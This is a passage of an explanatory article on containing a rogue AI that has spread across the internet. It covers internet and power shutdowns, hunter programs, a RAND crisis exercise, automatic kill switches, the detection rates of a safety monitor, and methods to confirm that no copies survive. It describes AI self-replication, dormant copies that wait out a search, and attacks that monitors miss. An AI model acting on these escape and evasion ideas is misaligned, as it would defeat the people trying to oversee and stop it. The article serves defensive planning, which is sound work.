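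Domain names may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Nearly 2,000 machines around the world share the work, and many other servers store earlier answers. If the root servers failed, most lookups would probably keep working for hours and fail after about a day. But a program can skip the directory and use numerical addresses, which people rarely know, so shutting down the root servers could hurt people more than the AI.

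Cutting physical connections would be more thorough. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and much of the traffic on land passes through exchanges where networks connect. By one estimate, data centres in a single Virginia county handled 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, and companies have private links and satellites.

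Cutting most of the routes is much easier than cutting all of them. Suppose 20 independent routes connect two regions, and the defenders have a 95% chance of cutting each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even a slow route could be enough, since a 500 GB file would take less than five days to send at 10 megabits per second, and messages between copies would need hardly any capacity.

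Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread, but it would not stop a copy already running on its own machine. Responders would still have to find and remove each copy, without using the internet to coordinate. Gruetzemacher thinks a partial shutdown could still help disrupt an AI, though copies would probably continue to spread.

### Programs that hunt other programs

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, although these tools are still highly speculative. One idea, from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and compete with it for computing power. They would also take computing power from the machines' owners, and somebody would have to remove them afterwards.

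A "hunter/killer AI" would be more selective. It would break into infected machines, find the rogue AI and delete it. It would need to recognise its target very reliably. If it checked 10 million machines and wrongly detected the rogue AI on one in 10,000, it would damage 1,000 uninfected machines.

The main danger is that people might lose control of the hunter as well. To defeat an opponent that adapts quickly, it might need so much freedom that its makers could not reliably restrain it. Vermeer suggests that greater computing power might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control. It could use entire data centres, whereas a rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines.

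Software that hunted for the AI worldwide would break into computers in countries that had not agreed to it. The FBI's warrants to delete the PlugX malware covered only machines in the United States.

Vermeer suggests combining the three measures, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and using nuclear pulses only if everything else failed. Gruetzemacher would instead use hunter programs mainly after other measures had contained the AI, because hunter programs cannot immediately cut off what the AI needs to run. But they need a connection to reach infected machines, so if defenders had already shut down the internet, they would have to reconnect it one piece at a time and clean each piece before moving to the next.

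### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would have to believe that an AI was responsible before it used any of these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran, starting in spring 2025, to explore how officials might handle such a crisis. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

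The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported worldwide, but nobody knew who was responsible. The players debated this in every run because their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks, so a government that wrongly blamed China could end up preparing to fight the country whose help it most needed.

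The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down without help from the companies that made and operated them.

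In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown. In all four runs, the players now said that cooperation with China was vital. They also wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, the players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Some players wanted the public to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others thought this would make the crisis worse.

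The exercises show why officials would want to identify the attacker, but not how long that would take, because the organisers told the players the attacker's identity. In the real Hugging Face case, the two companies took nine days from the start of the break-in to establish whose agents were responsible.

### Plans made in advance

The players wanted a detailed response plan in place before a crisis, and thought the United States did not have one. Gruetzemacher proposes one approach for accidents and another for an AI that deliberately resists control. In an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, circuit breakers would act automatically, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Against an AI that resists, officials would escalate in steps, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and finally power.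 They would relax each step only after confirming that it was safe to do so.

Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic switches for large-scale shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much harm. If software decided every hour whether to shut down a country's power grid, and wrongly chose to once in a million decisions, it would cause a false shutdown about once every 114 years. With similar systems in 100 countries, a false shutdown would happen somewhere nearly every year.

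Automatic shutdown is safer inside a single company, where a mistake mainly interrupts that company's own work. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules might have helped in June, when staff saw an alert but let the test continue.

Such a switch can be no more reliable than the alarm that triggers it. Axios describes Anthropic's published results for the software that monitored an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and tested the software ten times on each. The software missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. It therefore caught between 23% and 47% of attempts overall. An agent that kept trying different attacks would be more likely to get caught, but might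 have done some damage by then.

Barnett and colleagues suggest making it harder for an AI that has already escaped to obtain resources. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check their customers' identities more carefully, and governments could ask people not to help the AI. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

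### How anyone would know that no copy remained

Investigators who had stopped every copy they knew about would still have to decide whether it was safe to end the search. Inspecting machines at random would be a poor way to find the last few copies. Suppose a million machines could run the model, and investigators check a random 100,000 of them with a perfect test. If k copies remain on different machines, the chance of missing them all is about 0.9ᵏ. Investigators would have a 90% chance of missing a single copy, and even with 28 copies they would have about a 5% chance of finding none. They would have to check 950,000 machines to have a 95% chance of finding a single copy. In practice, they might also miss copies that were not running.

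They could learn more by comparing two separate searches. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, using this formula:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

The estimated total is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of copies that each search found and m is the number that both found. If one team finds 40 copies, another finds 50, and 30 copies are on both lists, the estimated total is about 67. The teams have found 60 different copies between them, so about seven are probably still missing. But the formula assumes that all copies are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If both teams look only for network traffic, they will both miss the copies that produce none, and the estimate will be too low.

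Waiting for a surviving copy to reveal itself has the same weakness. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that no copy remains, a 25% chance that an active one does and a 25% chance that only a dormant one does. Suppose also that an active copy has a 20% chance of revealing itself each month and a dormant one never does. After a year without any sign, the chance that an active copy remains falls to about 2%, but the chance that only a dormant one remains rises to about 33%. Further waiting could never reduce the total chance of a survivor below one third. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that no copy survives, just as a fall in Scud launches did not prove that launchers had been destroyed.

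A lack of visible activity is even weaker evidence that the AI is gone if the AI knows that people are waiting for its activity to stop. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns of could follow the news to learn when to restart. The surest protection would be to keep the restrictions permanently or replace the affected network and computing equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential.

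Records would probably be the best evidence. If the copies kept lists of one another, investigators who seized one machine might be able to account for the rest, as they could with the Qakbot botnet's database of infections. But records can be incomplete, as OpenAI found when its first count of its own running models missed one.

Destroying every copy may be the wrong aim, because investigators could use the model's weights and activity data to work out what it had done and to recognise other copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve both. Investigators would then be trying to establish that no copy was running, or could start, outside their control, while protecting the preserved weights from theft.

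### What a partial success would be worth

Stopping most of the copies could still prevent a great deal of harm, but how long the benefit lasted would depend on how fast the remaining copies replicated. If hunters stopped 90% of the copies and each of the rest kept making another every ten days on average, the system would return to its former size in about 23 days. If they stopped 99%, it would take about 46 days. If cloud companies and banks also made new machines so hard to get that each copy replicated only a tenth as often, recovering from the 99% loss would take about 460 days.

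After the first large round of shutdowns, slowing replication may therefore be a better use of effort than finding the last few copies. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI might survive in a contained state while society begins to recover, though recovery would be easier if nothing survived. The defenders could use the time to fix the security flaws the AI had exploited and develop better ways of recognising it.

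How much risk is acceptable depends on what one surviving copy could do. A copy that earns enough from odd jobs to rent one server is mostly a nuisance. If a single copy could repeatedly disable hospitals or power stations, stopping 99% of copies would not be nearly enough. The acceptable risk also depends on how much harm it does to keep the measures in place longer. Banks and cloud companies could keep checking identities for years, but a country without the internet would suffer more each week.
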